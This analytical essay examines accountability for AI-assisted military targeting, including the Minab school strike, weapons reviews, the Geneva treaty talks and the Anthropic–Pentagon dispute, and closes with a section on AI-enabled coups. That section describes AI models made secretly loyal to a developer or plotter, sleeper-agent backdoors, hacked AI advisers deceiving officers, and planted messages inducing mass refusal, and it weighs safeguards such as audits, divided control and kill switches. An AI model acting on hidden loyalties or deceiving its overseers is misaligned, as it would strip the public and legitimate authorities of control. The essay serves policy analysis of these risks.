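In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations committed by their autonomous weapons, whether or not any person was at fault. Victims would get money sooner, and states would have a reason to buy safer systems, though perhaps a weak one. At the *Vincennes* rates, a strike that killed 34 working adults and 123 children would cost about $29 million, or 0.05% of the $54 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group. Much higher payments would deter more, but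 no state has agreed to make them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy next to it in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, identified at least 157 dead by name. The dead included adults and children, and all the children were 13 or younger.

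The US military's initial inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the school strike in Iran, as Reuters first reported on 5 March (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Israel said it had no role, and two Israeli officials said nobody had discussed the target with Israeli forces beforehand (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

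The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Defense One (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The Decoder adds that the military overlooked a note saying the site was a school.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and hadn't adequately verified it. The mission judged this more than negligence because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". According to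 Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. The main claims about its part are these:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame people.
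- Defense One argues that Maven let the process run faster than people could validate each step.
- Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but argues that it sped the intelligence into a decision and left fewer chances to check it.

The last two claims are plausible inferences. To test them, investigators would have to publish when the building entered the target list, who looked at it and for how long. If officers approved it weeks before the war from a database ten years out of date, a much slower staff could have made the same mistake. If an officer received it that morning among hundreds of other targets, the system's speed matters much more. The warnings Congress heard in September, which Oliverio reported, were about AI targeting in general and don't settle what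 happened in Minab.

AI might also have prevented the strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts think an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a warning would make responsibility clearer. If the software had flagged a school and an officer had dismissed the warning, investigators would know who had the information and when.

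Without a record like that, the "should have known" standard is hard to apply. Information existed showing that the building was a school, but the analyst who should have updated the database, the staff who planned the strike and the commander who approved it were probably different people, and each could say that they trusted someone else's work. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known that the building was a school and that it would be full before midday, and for the prosecution of anyone responsible for war crimes. The UN mission attributed recklessness to the United States, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person was reckless.

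Even then, recklessness might not be enough. ICC judges ruled in 2009 that most crimes in the Rome Statute require more than recklessness, though other courts have accepted it for unlawful attacks. The ICC also currently has no jurisdiction, since neither Iran nor the United States is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for crimes on its territory, but the ICC could then also investigate Iranian leaders, whose government the same UN mission accused of crimes against humanity.

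That leaves the Pentagon to investigate itself. It began an independent inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but by July a related intelligence review was running late, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Democratic senators demanded the findings that month. In October the Pentagon reportedly planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) in the left-wing outlet Common Dreams.

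Even an honest inquiry may not lead to a trial. In 2015 an American gunship mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 of its personnel but prosecuted none, saying nobody had intended to hit a hospital. One argument for treating some disasters this way is that people tell investigators more if they don't fear prison. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires militaries to learn from Minab and reform. They can do that without convicting anyone, but the Pentagon hasn't published its report, so outsiders can't judge whether it has learned anything.

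### Three hundred new weapons a year

Lawyers could stop some unlawful attacks much earlier, while a weapon is still being designed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the weapon would cause needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Many countries that have joined aren't known to have a formal review procedure.

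Automated design would strain these offices. Suppose an office has ten lawyers and technical experts who each work 45 weeks a year, and a full review takes nine weeks of one person's time. The office can review 50 weapons a year. If AI produces 300 designs that the army wants to field, full reviews would take 2,700 weeks of work, six times the 450 weeks the staff work in a year.

The army could sort the drones before reviewing them. If 270 are old drones with a new battery or frame, a reviewer might clear each in a day. The remaining 30 would get a full review, and the total would fall to 324 weeks of work, well within the 450 available. But software updates would add more work than new batteries. If the army has 20 kinds of autonomous drone in service and updates the target recognition in each every month, it needs another 240 reviews a year. At a week each, they would raise the total to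 564 weeks, a quarter more than the office can manage. The army could cut the total to 444 weeks by updating its drones every two months, or it could hire more reviewers. Hiring a few would cost very little compared with the drones.

AI could also draft the legal reviews, although it might miss the same flaws as the AI that designed the weapon. A lawyer who signed six AI-written reviews a day would probably be blamed for failures they had little chance to prevent, which is what Elish means by a crumple zone.

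It is less clear whether Article 36 would cover an AI commander. The article applies to a new "means or method of warfare" as well as to weapons. Software that orders attacks plausibly fits that description, but states disagree on how far the duty to review extends to software that only advises. Reviewers would also struggle to predict what the AI would do. They can test a missile's accuracy, but an AI that plans campaigns could use lawful weapons unlawfully.

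### Who sets the limits now?

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes most new autonomous weapons pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive those reviews if there is an urgent military need, but the weapons must still pass a legal review. Weapons that let a person select the targets don't need the senior review, and neither do some systems that defend bases and vehicles under human supervision. An AI that planned a whole campaign could therefore avoid the senior review if an officer approved each target.

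The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and the update Trump ordered was due in early September. The Senate's bill would make the rule harder to weaken.

Most governments also want an international rule. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons to be concluded by the end of 2026. In November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

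An all-night session ended just before 5 am on 21 November without agreement on a binding treaty. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Instead, the parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the work is due to finish by 2028 and that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the text.

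The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) treated the result as a beginning, while Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) was less hopeful. The pessimists have the better case, since the same states can use the same veto in 2028. Supporters of a pact could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules, but the United States, Russia and China never joined those two treaties.

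A treaty on autonomous weapons could also not cover AI commanders. If it applies only to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, a state could still let AI plan the war, choose the targets and write the orders, as long as a person launched the attacks.

There is no treaty, and the Pentagon can change its own directive, so a supplier's contract became one of the few outside limits. The statement *Discussions with the Department of War* was published on 26 February 2026, two days before the strike on Minab. In it, Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's two restrictions on the military's use of Claude, which cover mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for such weapons.

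According to Amodei, the Pentagon would contract only with companies that allowed "any lawful use". It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to force the change under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They aren't quite contradictory, because the more an army depends on a supplier, the more reason it has to fear that supplier's veto.

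The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either forbidden use but wouldn't let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. There is a serious democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Amodei. A general also can't base plans on software whose maker may object halfway through a war. Amodei had already addressed this concern, saying that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and that, to his knowledge, the two restrictions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. The phrase "any lawful use" also offers less protection than it seems to, because there is so little law on autonomous weapons.

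The Pentagon carried out the first threat. An appeals court has upheld the designation, so it stands unless a higher court reverses it. Most classified AI work has moved to other suppliers, which shows that one company's refusal can prevent little when its competitors are willing to do the work.

The refusal could still matter in court. Suppose a model's maker has said publicly that such models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If an official approves a weapon that runs on that model and it destroys a clinic, the official would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

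## What if no soldier is left to refuse an order?

Courts usually deal with an unlawful order after somebody has carried it out. Soldiers can stop it earlier by refusing, so a ruler who wants to cancel an election or fire on a crowd has to worry about whether they will obey. If AI replaced the soldiers and their officers, the ruler might not need anyone's agreement.

### When soldiers refused, and when they obeyed

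In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Elite paratroopers backed them, but the army there also included many conscripts. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey the plotters. Conscripts heard it on transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was supposed to lead the assault, refused to take part. The attack never came, and the plotters gave up the next day.

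Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* helps explain why a few refusals can matter so much. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people take power, summarises it in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers don't want to kill each other, so most try to join whichever side they expect to win. That is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. During the Algiers coup, de Gaulle could answer the plotters on the air, and each conscript knew that the others had heard him too.

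But soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and later jailed him, and the army cleared the streets anyway, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. The commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first, though others dropped out once the shooting began.

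An AI that reliably refused such orders would have behaved far better than those men. Human armies are a poor guarantee against atrocities, but a ruler can't be sure they will obey. Someone planning a coup faces the same uncertainty, and has to ask for help from people who might report the plot.

### How a small group could do without them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this uncertainty:

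1. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those others.
3. A few people could gain control of that AI.
4. So a few people, or even one, could seize power, including in an established democracy.

The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers completely. It is not about Maven or today's drones. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways the third step could happen.

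The simplest route to a coup is an AI force openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. Developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify what to do when the two conflict. Nobody has to be planning a coup at that point. Davidson thinks programming such robots to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal under current American law.

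AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might order its automated researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Each model would pass that loyalty to its successor, until one of them controlled an army's weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a behaviour until something triggers it. But Forethought accepts that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to build into a leading model unnoticed.

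The third way is exclusive access to superhuman AI, which could work even if the army were still human. A small group could use it to design weapons in secret, hack the other side's machines or outmanoeuvre its opponents politically. In another scenario, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers rely on and use it to tell them all that the coup has already succeeded. The adviser would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but it could give each officer a different and more convincing message.

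Davidson thinks plotters could succeed with only 10% of the machines secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

A ruler could also test orders privately on AI generals before issuing them. Suppose a president has lost an election and wants the army to surround parliament. If he approaches 20 human generals, and each has a 10% chance of reporting him, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. With AI generals, he can try 20 justifications on a private copy. If each has a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and he can then use it on every machine that runs the same model. Forethought recommends that developers log and review how people use their models, which would make each attempt risky again, provided that the president doesn't choose the reviewers.

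The argument is weakest on how soon this could happen. A new regime also needs people to run power stations, collect taxes and grow food. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned the country to more democratic rule after much of society turned against it. He thinks powerful AI could replace uncooperative workers too, but that would require a largely automated economy, which no country is close to having. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and calls the number "very made up". That estimate should carry little weight, but the first three steps of the argument are plausible enough to matter when a government decides what kind of army to build.

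### Rulers who fear their own armies

Machine soldiers would attract some rulers for the same reason they worry democrats. The earlier motives for delegation, such as speed and jamming, concern foreign enemies, but Hill and Gerras add that totalitarian regimes also see their own militaries as a threat. Autonomous systems would give these regimes more central control and make them less dependent on soldiers who might one day challenge them.

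Hill and Gerras offer no example of a regime that has bought autonomous weapons for this reason, but the motive is plausible. In June 2023, a column of Wagner mercenaries drove most of the way to Moscow, and few Russian units tried to stop it. Vladimir Putin might well have preferred autonomous weapons, whose obedience would not have depended on soldiers' views about who should win.

But a dictator who replaced generals with AI would have to trust the people who trained it. He might not be able to tell whether it was secretly loyal to its developer, or to a security chief who supervised the project. He could come to fear 50 engineers instead of 500 generals, though he may still prefer this because he can watch 50 people more closely.

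Generals stage coups as well as refuse to join them. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by military or other elites between 1950 and 2010. In a country where the army regularly overthrows elected governments, AI commanders that actually obeyed the law could make democracy safer. Established democracies have less to gain, because their armies almost never try to take power. Their greater danger is an elected leader who gradually removes the checks on his power, and an obedient AI army would help him remove the rest.

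### Would the safeguards work?

Amodei accepts that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to reject. He suggests training autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. His company, Anthropic, has tried something similar with its general-purpose models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If Claude is persuaded that one group should gain outsized power, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

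Training an AI to refuse unlawful orders works best when the order is obviously unlawful. A clever president would make the order look lawful by declaring an emergency and telling troops to "protect" parliament. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior American commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home. Developers can't solve this problem simply by training an AI to follow the law if lawyers disagree about what a general should do.

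Developers could have the AI predict how a committee of judges would rule and obey the predicted ruling. But Forethought points out that the committee could then stage a coup itself. Real courts can't, because soldiers would ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to govern. The AI could instead predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, which is better but harder to define.

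Somebody would also have to verify the training. Testers can use a model's digital fingerprint to check that the drones are running the version they examined, but that doesn't prove that this version has no hidden loyalty. In a 2025 AXRP interview, Davidson proposes that competing developers audit each other's systems and that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure store, so that testers with better tools could examine them years later. A plotter could then never be sure of having destroyed the evidence. Davidson said very few researchers were working on deliberately hidden loyalties at the time. The auditors would also need to answer to people outside the leader's control, such as legislators from several parties.

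A second safeguard is to divide control. Forethought suggests that different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or that large groups could move only after several people had approved the order. If an army had 100,000 drones and no officer could command more than 1,000, a coup leader who wanted all of them would need 100 officers to agree. This takes little effort and preserves some of the uncertainty a coup leader faces with a human army. But a president can find 100 loyal officers much more easily than 100,000 loyal soldiers. Davidson would also divide control between companies, so that one developer's AI might operate a robot while another's could shut it down.

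Amodei also suggests giving the courts or a legal review panel an off switch. Forethought wants the switch hard-coded, so that it doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. But an enemy would want to use the switch to disable the army during a war. Suppose a court, a parliamentary committee and a review panel each hold a key. An attacker, whether a foreign enemy or a president planning a coup, has an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each key.

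| Keys needed to stop the force | Chance that an enemy can stop it | Chance that a plotter can keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

A president who appointed the judges and leads the majority in parliament may effectively hold two keys already, which would defeat the compromise of requiring two. The switch also works only if its signal reaches the weapons, and a drone that chooses its own targets because the enemy is jamming it can't receive one. Engineers could make the drone shut down unless it received fresh permission every day, but then the enemy could ground it by jamming. That risk would matter less for drones based at home in peacetime, which are the ones a plotter would want.

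Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, ideally including police work. Forethought suggests a similar rule against firing on citizens, with exceptions for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. The country would then have to keep some human troops, because only they could put down a rebellion.

A ban on drones attacking anything inside their own country is clearer than an order to respect the constitution. The United States could program its drones this way, and testers could check that the ban worked. Ukraine couldn't, because it is fighting mostly on its own territory. Its drones would have to distinguish invaders from citizens, and a ruler could label protesters as foreign agents. Anyone able to update the software could remove the ban, so the government would need to divide control over updates.

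### Would a military buy a machine that can refuse?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that it would be reluctant to use AI that can refuse orders. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, objected to a company having a "different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution", according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. He also accused Anthropic of trying to impose "corporate laws" on Americans (Fortune, 2026). In another Fortune article (2026), he warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military.

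The courts have disagreed about Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against it (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That case concerned a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic lost the September appeal, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

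The military may get a more obedient version of Claude. Anthropic wrote its constitution for "mainline, general-purpose models", according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, so specialised military models may follow different rules. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, infers that the government version of Claude can still refuse but does so less often. That is a reasonable guess, but that version's rules aren't public.

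Armies already accept people who can refuse orders. American troops have a duty to disobey orders that are clearly unlawful, but that duty comes from the country's law, and a soldier who refuses wrongly can face a court martial. Michael has a fair point that a company shouldn't write the military's rules. It would be best for Congress to write them and require every supplier to train its models to refuse the same unlawful orders. Generals could then plan around the rules, and no supplier would lose a contract for including them. A president with a compliant majority in Congress could still weaken the rules, but would have to do it in public.

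### When refusal is the danger

A machine that can refuse orders might refuse one it should obey. During an invasion, the enemy might plant messages suggesting that the orders to resist came from an illegitimate government. If every unit ran the same model, these messages could make the whole army stop fighting at once. Human soldiers would probably recover from a false rumour sooner, because some would doubt it and argue with the rest.

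Refusal can also be too weak to stop a plot. Anthropic's absolute rules restrict what Claude does and don't require it to prevent others from doing harm. Anthropic chose this because it makes Claude more predictable, and a machine that refuses is much safer than one that joins in. But if 10% of an army's machines were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% merely refused to help him, they would leave him unopposed.

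Developers could instead train the machines to fight against a coup. That army would decide for itself when the government is no longer legitimate, and if it judged wrongly, it would itself be staging a coup. It might also be too loyal to the existing law. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan points out that the United States exists because part of another country broke away illegally. Davidson agrees that a state automating its army would be deciding in advance which side the army would take in such a crisis, perhaps without noticing.

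A more modest design would have the machines refuse, stay where they are and immediately alert several independent institutions. Forethought recommends alerts of this kind. People would then decide whether a coup was under way, but they could stop one only if the country had kept enough human soldiers to confront the machines that obeyed.
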